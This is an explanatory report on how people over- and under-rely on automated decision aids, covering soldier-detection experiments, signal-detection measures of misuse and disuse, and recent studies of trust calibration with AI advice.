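In the reward experiments, students answered each slide before they saw the aid's answer, and most of them refused to rely on a better aid. The Cameron team showed students the aid's answer first, using photographs of the same terrain and the same kind of contrast detector, and reported that the students relied on the aid too much. The order of the answers may explain the difference, but the procedures also differ in other ways, and the researchers' measure of over-reliance can make sensible use of an aid look like misuse.

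### The aid-first results

In the 2001 *Military Psychology* experiment, Dzindolet compared students' errors on slides the aid got right with their errors on slides it got wrong. Students' error rate was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The three aids were right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and their reliability did not change this pattern.

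Dzindolet and colleagues treat the first figure as a measure of misuse and the second as a measure of disuse, and conclude that misuse was more common. They calculated both figures using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from background noise. Each figure is one minus the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, so it is not a simple count of wrong answers. Reading the figures as "27% of slides" and "13% of slides" does little harm, as long as readers treat them as approximate.

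Students still got nearly three quarters of the slides right when the aid was wrong, so even taken at face value, the figures don't show that they followed it blindly.

In research reported in 2003, participants frequently disagreed with an aid that was never wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to over-rely. They could not over-rely on this aid, because it had no errors to follow, and every disagreement with it was a mistake. It is unclear why they disagreed so often. They may not have known that the aid was perfect, and a student who feels sure she saw a soldier has little reason to change her answer if she thinks the aid can be wrong.

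We also can't tell how much students relied on the aid from how often they disagreed with it, unless we know how they would have done alone. A student who would have been wrong on 20% of slides without the aid, and who disagrees with it on 10%, has let it correct half of her mistakes.

### Automation bias

Dzindolet and colleagues explain the aid-first results with *automation bias*, a term that Mosier and Skitka introduced in 1996 for using an automated answer as a shortcut instead of searching and thinking carefully. In the extreme case, a person adopts the aid's answer, while in milder cases she makes up her own mind but gives the aid's answer too much weight. Layton, Smith and McCoy found a similar effect in 1994. Pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who did not receive it.

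In the aid-second procedure, a student gives her own answer before she sees the aid's, so she can't use the aid's answer as a shortcut. This would explain why students over-relied on the aid only when it answered first.

Dzindolet and colleagues distinguish automation bias, the use of an aid's answer as a shortcut, from the "bias toward automation", the high expectations that students had of the program before the first slide. They expect that people would use another person's answer as a shortcut in the same way. If so, automation bias is not specific to machines, and a student who saw a classmate's answers first should show it too.

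Some evidence suggests that an aid can cause errors people would not otherwise make. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared how people handled the same events with and without an automated decision aid. People with the aid made omission errors, failing to act because the aid had not flagged a problem, and the comparison showed that the aid caused these errors, rather than a general tendency towards complacency. But *Automation* also reports that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail. A fallible aid will usually have both effects, and whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails.

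The explanation fits the soldier-detection task less well than it fits flight planning. A pilot who accepts a poor plan could have kept looking for a better one. In the soldier task, the photograph has disappeared by the time the aid's answer appears, so the answer can't cut a student's search short. But she could still accept the answer instead of deciding for herself what an ambiguous shape was.

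She might also look less carefully at each photograph because she knows the aid will give an answer. People often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that a person working with an aid may do the same. They expect more loafing when the aid seems better than its user, because her effort then seems less necessary.

However, people usually take shortcuts to save effort, and the soldier-detection task requires little. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 flight simulation, participants over-relied on the automation when they had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring it was their only task. Students in the soldier-detection experiments also had a single task, so if people over-rely to save effort, these students should have shown little over-reliance.

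Dzindolet and colleagues call their evidence for automation bias "indirect" because it comes from comparing two separate studies. They also accept that automation bias can't be the full explanation, since it doesn't show why soldiers would switch off a device whose answer they could see before they fired.

### Other differences between the procedures

A student who sees the aid's answer first can choose to follow it only on slides she is unsure about. The reward choice is all-or-nothing, so she could sensibly rely on the aid for difficult slides and still refuse to base her whole payment on it.

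The two decisions also feel different to a participant. If she sees the aid's answer and then presses the key for "present", the answer is still hers, and she has not had to admit that the program is better than she is. She is much more likely to worry about fairness and control when a researcher asks whose answers should determine her reward.

The student may not notice that she is relying on the aid. In the aid-first procedure, nobody asks her whether she wants to use it, so it can influence her judgment of a blurry slide without her deciding to let it. This would be an example of the failure to recognise a choice that Beck and colleagues describe.

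Answering first could also affect how accurate a participant thinks the aid is. If she has already answered "absent" and the aid then answers "present", she may defend her own answer. If she sees the aid's "present" before making up her mind, she has no answer to defend and may reinterpret a vague shape as a soldier. The aid would then seem more accurate when it answers first, even if its answers were identical in both procedures.

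The reward is a less likely explanation, although being paid for correct answers might have made students more careful about trusting a program. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas emissions data from company reports. Financial incentives had no consistent effect, and people's attitudes to AI better predicted whether they relied on it too much.

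Other research suggests that order alone may not matter much. Weigmann, McCarley and colleagues (2006), in *Age and automation interact to influence performance of a simulated luggage screening task*, found that people depended on automation to a similar degree whether its cue came before or after the image, according to a later paper that McCarley co-wrote. Luggage screening resembles searching for a camouflaged soldier, since both involve finding a target in a cluttered picture. Order may matter more in other settings. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compares advice shown with the faces to advice shown separately, and concludes that no single arrangement suits every use.

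### What counts as misuse?

We should first ask whether the students over-relied at all. Dzindolet and colleagues begin their technical report by defining misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would give better results. Their 2003 paper on trust and reliance instead scores misuse when participants err more often on slides where the aid is wrong than on slides where it is right. The 2001 experiment uses the same comparison.

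The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a student errs on 20% of slides when working alone and her aid errs on 10%. If she copies all its answers, her error rate is 1.00 on the slides it gets wrong and 0 on the slides it gets right, which looks like the worst possible misuse. Yet she makes only 20 errors in 200 slides, half as many as she would make alone.

If she ignores the aid, her error rate is .20 whether the aid is right or wrong. The error-rate measure therefore shows equal misuse and disuse, even though she makes 40 errors and gets no benefit from a good aid.

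A student who follows the aid's advice avoids an error when it is right and risks one when it is wrong, so any use of the aid pushes her error rates on the two kinds of slide apart. A higher error rate on the slides the aid got wrong is therefore good evidence that its answers influenced her, but it doesn't show that they influenced her too much.

The slides could also produce the difference. If the aid tends to fail on photographs that people also find difficult, students will make more errors on those slides even if they never look at its answers. People who worked without an aid can serve as a check, because their errors show how difficult the same slides are.

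Comparing aided with unaided people also shows whether the aid does harm. The two figures from 2001, .27 and .13, are not by themselves evidence of harm.

Relying too much on an aid can do harm even when the aid could be useful. Suppose an aid is always right when it answers "absent" but right only two times out of three when it answers "present". If half of 200 slides contain a soldier, it will answer "present" on 150 slides, 50 of them empty. A student who would make 40 errors alone will make 50 if she copies every answer, so she is misusing the aid on either definition. If she accepts every "absent" and uses her own judgment on the rest, she can expect to make 30.

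### Comparing people with an ideal user

Doing better with a good aid than without it is a low standard, because a person can meet it and still miss most of the benefit the aid could provide. Researchers therefore also compare people with a statistically ideal user, who makes the best possible use of both the aid's answer and what she saw herself.

Suppose half of the slides contain a soldier and the aid is right 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives. When it answers "present", the odds are 9 to 1 that a soldier is there. The ideal user then answers "present" too, unless what she saw points towards an empty slide by more than 9 to 1. So she follows the aid when she is unsure and overrules it only when her own evidence is very strong. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and she overrules it much more readily.

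*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, gives the calculation. The measure of skill is *d′* ("d prime"), or sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and close to 5 for someone who is almost perfect. It is calculated as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of soldiers that a person reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of empty slides on which she reports one, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A student who is right on 80% of both kinds of slide has a *d′* of about 1.68.

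If the aid is right with probability *p*, the ideal user moves her cutoff for answering "present" by

*k* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *d′*

in the direction of the aid's answer. Her error rate is then Φ(−*d′*/2 − *k*) when the aid is right and Φ(−*d′*/2 + *k*) when it is wrong, where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. For the student who is right on 80% of slides, this gives the following results with the three aids from the 2001 experiment. The last column applies the students' average error rates, .13 and .27, to each aid.

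| Aid's accuracy | Ideal user's errors when the aid is right | Ideal user's errors when the aid is wrong | Ideal user's errors overall | Errors from always following the aid | Errors at the students' average rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 68% | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| 75% | 7% | 43% | 16% | 25% | 17% |
| 60% | 14% | 27% | 19% | 40% | 19% |

The ideal user makes more errors when the aid is wrong, whichever aid she has. She would therefore appear to misuse every aid under the error-rate measure, and to misuse the best aid most, although she is right to rely on it most.

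The students' actual rates almost exactly match those of an ideal user with the weakest aid. With the best aid, the same rates suggest that the students relied on it too little. They would have erred on about 14% of slides, but could have cut this to 10% by copying the aid's answers. An experiment that seems to show misuse may therefore also involve considerable disuse.

This calculation is only a rough check, because .27 and .13 are averages over all three aids, and students with the best aid may have differed somewhat from the average. The ideal user's results also depend on the assumption that a student alone would get 20% of slides wrong, though the comparison with always following the best aid does not.

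Bartlett and McCarley (2017) made this kind of comparison directly in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. Across three experiments, 113 people looked at images made of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. The task was difficult because the more common colour made up only about 52% of each image. After some practice, participants did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid.

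The aid gave its answer a second before the image appeared, and the image stayed on the screen until the participant responded. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct. These conditions seem ideal for automation bias, because participants could have accepted an early, accurate answer and saved themselves the trouble of examining the dots.

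Yet participants relied on the aid too little. They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the aid, but they would have been right more often if they had always copied its answers.

Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' sensitivity with that of seven strategies for combining two opinions. The table combines data from all three experiments. A positive number means the strategy would have done better than the participants.

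| Strategy | How it reaches an answer | Predicted *d′* minus participants' *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the strength of both sides' evidence, giving the more accurate side more weight | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the strength of both sides' evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Makes ideal use of the aid's yes-or-no answer | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if both sides do | +0.46 |
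| Best decides | Always uses the more accurate side's answer | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Settles disagreements by following the aid 93% of the time, at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

The ideal user of the soldier-detection aid corresponds to the optimal contingent criterion. The first two strategies require knowing how strong the aid's evidence is, which participants could see in only two of the experiments. Seeing it didn't seem to help them. The aid raised *d′* by 0.48 in the first experiment, where participants saw the strength of its evidence, and by 0.55 in the second, where they saw only its answer. Adding points for correct answers in the third experiment made no clear difference either.

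Participants did better than a coin toss but worse than if they had let whichever was more accurate, themselves or the aid, decide. Their overall sensitivity was close to what probability matching predicts, but the pattern of their answers didn't fit that strategy. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that participants moved their cutoff towards the aid's answer but not far enough. They estimate that the average shift was about half the ideal size.

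If people move towards the aid's answer but not far enough, that would help explain how the same behaviour can look like both misuse and disuse. The students in the 2001 experiment did move towards the aid's answer, so they made more errors when it was wrong, which the error-rate measure counted as misuse. But if they moved only part of the way, those with a good aid would also have ignored much of its useful advice, which is disuse. Seeing the aid's answer first wouldn't have to turn people who distrust an aid into people who trust it too much.

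People also seem to adjust too little to how good an aid is. In the table for the soldier-detection task, the ideal user's error rate on slides the aid gets wrong rises from 27% to 68% as the aid improves, because she follows a better aid much more often. The students showed no such change. *Leaving money on the table* found the same failure by comparing people with an ideal user. Aided performance was always below the ideal, and furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people have most to gain from following the aid. The researchers concluded that people do not increase their reliance enough when the aid is better or the task is harder.

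## What would bring trust into line with the aid's reliability?

If people adjust their trust too little to how good an aid is, they need to trust a good aid more than a bad one and, ideally, to trust either one more on the slides it handles well. Making them trust the aid more is not enough. The soldier-detection experiments suggest three remedies: showing people a running count of errors, hiding the aid's individual answers, and explaining exactly where the aid fails. All three have drawbacks, and recent experiments with AI aids show how hard it is to give people a usable warning.

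### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match a system's capability. One is *calibration*, which is how closely a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. If an aid will make 20 errors in the next 200 slides, a student who expects 20 is well calibrated. A student who expects 60 distrusts the aid, and one who expects 5 overtrusts it.

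*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three groups of students have aids that are right 90%, 75% and 60% of the time, and all three groups estimate their aid's accuracy at about 75%. That estimate is right on average, but it is useless for deciding which aid to rely on. If the groups instead guessed 70%, 55% and 40%, they would underrate every aid by 20 points, so their calibration would be poor but their resolution would be perfect. Lee and See cite experiments in which trust changed a lot with the automation's capability for some people and little for others, so resolution probably varies from person to person.

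*Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With the aid that is always right when it answers "absent" but right only two times out of three when it answers "present", a student with high functional specificity accepts every "absent" and doubts every "present". If some of the photographs were taken at dusk, when a contrast detector might make more mistakes, a student with high temporal specificity would trust the aid less for those slides and more again for slides taken in daylight.

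The reward choice neither requires specificity nor shows it, because the student only has to know whether the aid makes fewer errors overall than she does. A person who sees the aid's answer before giving her own can use much more detailed knowledge.

### Raising trust in good and bad aids alike

Trust can rise without becoming better calibrated, as an example with invented numbers shows. A person errs on 20% of slides, a superior aid on 10% and an inferior aid on 30%. At first, 20% of people rely on whichever aid they have, and the rest rely on themselves. An explanation of why the aid might err then raises the share who rely on it to 60%, whether the aid is superior or inferior. Much the same happened when Dzindolet and colleagues gave students such an explanation.

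| | Average error with the superior aid | Average error with the inferior aid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of people rely on the aid | 18% | 22% |
| 60% of people rely on the aid | 14% | 26% |
| Everyone makes the better choice | 10% | 20% |

If half of the people have each aid, the average error is 20% both before and after the explanation, even though the explanation changes what two in five people do. If everyone made the better choice, the average would be 15%.

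Average error changes by the increase in the share of people relying on the aid, multiplied by the difference between the aid's error rate and the person's. Raising trust therefore helps if most aids in use are better than their users. Even if nobody would issue an aid that is worse than most users, an aid can be worse than a very good user, and the same aid might err on 30% of slides in terrain its designers never tried.

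The same trade-off arises with a single aid, because some of its answers are right and some are wrong. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, measured how much people gained or lost from the advice of a supposed AI. Those who trusted it more gained more from its correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from its incorrect advice (−0.39).

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

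An overall error rate doesn't show this trade-off, so researchers increasingly report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that did so. The simplest measures are *over-reliance* (accepting incorrect advice) and *under-reliance* (rejecting correct advice). These measures overstate the AI's influence, because a person who agrees with correct advice may have known the answer anyway.

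In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that leave such cases out. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched their answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Researchers can only calculate these measures if people answer before seeing the advice, as in the aid-second procedure. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this kind of sequence.

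These measures are easy to apply to the student who errs on 40 of 200 slides and has an aid that errs on 20. If their errors are independent, only she is wrong on 36 slides, only the aid is wrong on 16, and both are wrong on 4. Let *A* be the share of the 36 on which she switches to the aid's correct answer, and *S* the share of the 16 on which she keeps her own correct answer. Her final number of errors is

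4 + 36(1 − *A*) + 16(1 − *S*).

| How she settles disagreements | *A* | *S* | Errors in 200 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Always follows the aid | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Judges each case with some skill | 0.7 | 0.6 | 21 |

When *A* and *S* add up to 1, a student switches as often when the aid is wrong as when it is right, so she isn't telling good answers from bad. Only the student in the last row does better at this, and she still makes slightly more errors than someone who copies the aid. A remedy can therefore make people better at telling good answers from bad and still leave them making more errors than if they had always followed a good aid, so researchers need the total number of errors as well as the two separate scores.

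Raees and Papangelis also list which interventions improved reliance. Seeking a second opinion helped, as did "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by committing to an answer first. Several types of explanation had no effect, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty. These findings are tentative, because most entries rest on only one or two experiments and 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Cognitive forcing is also a remedy for over-reliance, whereas the problem among students in the aid-second procedure was disuse, even though they already committed to an answer first.

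### Warning people in advance

Peters and Scharlau tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell people to be careful. In four experiments, 131 people sorted pictures into two categories. Some saw abstract shapes that followed a rule, and others saw images that were either real photographs or AI-generated. They worked alone in one session and with advice in the next. The researchers made up the advice so that they could control its accuracy. It was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, then 90% again.

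All participants heard that the AI performed well but could make mistakes. Half also heard that its errors could be very obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting those errors, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

If anything, the sceptical instruction made performance slightly worse. With advice, sensitivity (*d′*) rose by 0.85 among people who had received the instruction and by 0.89 among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The instructed group gained more in only one of the four experiments. Across the experiments, they gained less from correct advice, and this difference was reliable, but they lost almost as much as the others from incorrect advice (0.64 against 0.68). The instruction told them to doubt the AI without helping them work out when it was wrong.

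Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that accompany AI chatbots. They mention another experiment in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

Their participants' trust also followed the quality of the advice loosely, which is poor temporal specificity by Lee and See's standard. Trust hardly changed after the block in which accuracy was 75%, and fell only once accuracy dropped further. It stayed low after the advice recovered, although people's performance with the advice returned to its earlier level.

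A more useful warning might describe the system's actual weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 418 people in the United Kingdom in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). Participants evaluated an AI system that classified skin lesions as harmless or as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, they saw a picture of the lesion, scores for how likely it was to be melanoma and how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

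Before the task, each participant received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions;
- two examples in which the AI was confident;
- two examples in which it was not confident;
- one example of each kind;
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Each participant also received one of five sets of cases, and the AI performed better on some sets than others. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between participants' ratings and six benchmarks of the AI's performance, such as its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases the participant had seen.

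Only the disclosure of limitations had a reliable effect, and only on the case-by-case ratings. Compared with the group that saw no examples, and after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, disclosure made a significant difference to trust on three of the six benchmarks and to estimated accuracy on four. It had no reliable effect on a general trust questionnaire at the end. Whether the examples showed a confident or an unconfident AI made no detectable difference.

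Surprisingly, people who had seen how easily the AI could go wrong trusted its predictions more than people who had seen no examples, by about 6 points out of 100. Perhaps openness about its errors reassured them, as the explanation of the contrast detector's errors seems to have reassured students. The increase improves calibration only if trust was too low to begin with.

Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. Trust fell slightly, and the decline was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the introductions. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help. The researchers could not fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed. More importantly, participants were never told which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. The same is true of a student who watches the contrast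 detector without feedback.

The set of cases seemed to matter much more than the introduction. It explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust ratings were calibrated, and the introduction added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that hands-on experience was the strongest influence. But part of this result comes from the way they measured calibration. If everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70, people whose AI had been right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated and people whose AI had been right 50% of the time would not, even though nobody had noticed how often their AI was right. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction another 5%.

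### Running totals

Telling a student how many errors she and the aid each made gives her the information she needs for the reward choice. Such feedback reduced disuse in the earlier experiments. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that feedback after every slide might also have made students in the aid-first experiment respond to how reliable their aid was. But Bartlett and McCarley's participants had feedback after every trial and still relied too little on a good aid. Some people will also accept the totals and still prefer their own answers. Scenario training may reduce this problem.

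The biggest drawback is that someone has to know the right answers. An experimenter knows them, but a gunner may never find out whether the aid was right. His totals would have to come from training, where the light, the terrain and the enemy's camouflage may all be different.

Early totals can also mislead. If a student errs on 20% of slides and the aid on 10%, independently, she has about a 13% chance of having made fewer errors than the aid after 20 slides. The chance falls to about 6% after 50 slides and well under 1% after 200. A designer could withhold the totals until they are more reliable, but by then the student will have formed an opinion without them.

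People can respond sensibly to an AI's record when they see the results quickly and have something at stake. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in nine teams with AI teammates. An AI could answer some questions on its own, and a wrong answer could lose its team points. Players could "mute" an AI to stop it answering these questions for the rest of the game. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether players muted it.

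Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of the muting decisions came after the ideal moment, so the AI might already have lost points by then. People who judge an aid by its record have to see some errors before they can act on them.

### Hiding individual answers

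In the 2003 experiments, students relied appropriately on a better aid when they received continuous feedback and did not see the aid's individual answers. But hiding the answers also prevents people from catching the aid's mistakes. How much this matters depends on how many mistakes they could have caught.

Hiding the aid's answers may do little harm when the aid errs on 10% of slides. Over 200 slides, an ideal user who sees the answers would make about 16 errors, and someone who leaves every slide to the aid would make 20. At the average error rates from the 2001 experiment, people would make about 29, so hiding the answers would help them if they then chose to leave every slide to the aid.

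Hiding the aid's answers does much more harm if the aid fails on easy slides. If all 20 of its errors involve soldiers in plain view, a person who can see its answers could correct every one. Such mistakes do the most to put people off an aid, so hiding the answers protects their trust, but it also keeps them from correcting the errors they could fix most easily.

Hidden answers also make it harder to notice that an aid has got worse. Suppose its error rate jumps from 10% to 40% after slide 100. Its error rate over all slides so far would not rise above the student's own 20% until after slide 150. Counting only the last 20 slides would reveal the change sooner but cause more false alarms about the aid.

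People and aids also cannot divide the work if the answers are hidden. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that the setting that works best for an aid alone is not always best for the aid and its user together. A detector that answers "present" at the slightest hint of a soldier will make many errors on its own, but it could still help someone who can check each photograph and reject the false alarms.

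### Saying where the aid will fail

If an explanation identified the doubtful slides, people could question the aid's answers on those and accept the rest. Suppose the aid errs on 20 of 200 slides, and a warning marks 40 slides, including 15 of those errors. A student who follows the aid on the other 160 slides will make 5 errors. If she judges the marked slides herself and errs on 20% of them, she will make 8 more, for a total of 13, compared with 20 if she followed the aid on every slide.

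But slides that confuse the aid may also confuse her. If she errs on half of the marked slides, her total will be 25 errors, more than if she had ignored the warning. The warning helps only if she errs on fewer than 37.5% of the marked slides, which is the aid's error rate on them. A warning that marked 40 slides at random would contain about 4 of the aid's errors, and following it would raise her total to 24. A specific warning is therefore useful only if it is accurate and the person is better than the aid on the cases it covers.

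Many AI systems can report how probable they consider each possible answer, which might serve as such a warning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared these probabilities with written explanations. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles, and in another, 80 answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. The results therefore show how people handle a fallible aid, not how often such systems err in general.

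| Task | What people saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Logic questions | AI-written explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Logic questions | Expert-written explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
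| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

In the logic task, only people with the AI-written explanations did better than the 60% they would have scored by always copying the AI. These explanations made people more likely both to accept correct answers and to correct wrong ones, which a general increase in trust could not do. People can check a written argument step by step, so the explanations may have helped them solve the questions themselves.

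In the visual task, the differences between types of support could have been due to chance. A smaller experiment with 27 students suggests that explanations of visual puzzles can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when students saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation as well made them more confident, but their accuracy was 49%. Looking for a soldier is more like the visual task, and the photograph disappears before anyone could check an explanation against it.

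Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate people and the AI would have been together in the visual task if the AI's answer were used when the AI rated it much more probable than any other, and the person's answer were used otherwise. This combination would have been right 69.5% of the time. It is a promising compromise between hiding every AI answer and showing them all, but nobody in the experiment worked this way. It also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, and in the logic task the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

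Gor and colleagues found the same weakness in their tournament. For some questions, players gave an initial answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

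A second opinion could also do harm. When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer, they failed to take up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Overall, the players missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7%.

The teams also improved with practice, and their share of wrong answers on these questions fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. Unlike the people who evaluated skin lesions, they were experts, played many rounds and competed for points. They chose new AI teammates before each round, so they may have become better at picking an AI without becoming better at judging its individual answers.

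A designer could try to correct the probabilities so that, for example, answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Computer scientists also call this calibration, but it is a property of the system, not of anyone's trust. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this correction with forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Participants said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan, and then saw what happened. Correcting the probabilities did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to the predictions.

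Correcting the probabilities and then exaggerating them did work. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. According to the formula that Nizri and colleagues used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. A student who was right 80% of the time, and who discounted the aid's accuracy in this way but not her own, would think herself slightly better than an aid with half her error rate. Stating a higher figure compensates for the discount, and people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely, although they did not report more trust in the system. But the exaggerated figures are not true, and a user who kept count would eventually find that the aid was right less often than stated.
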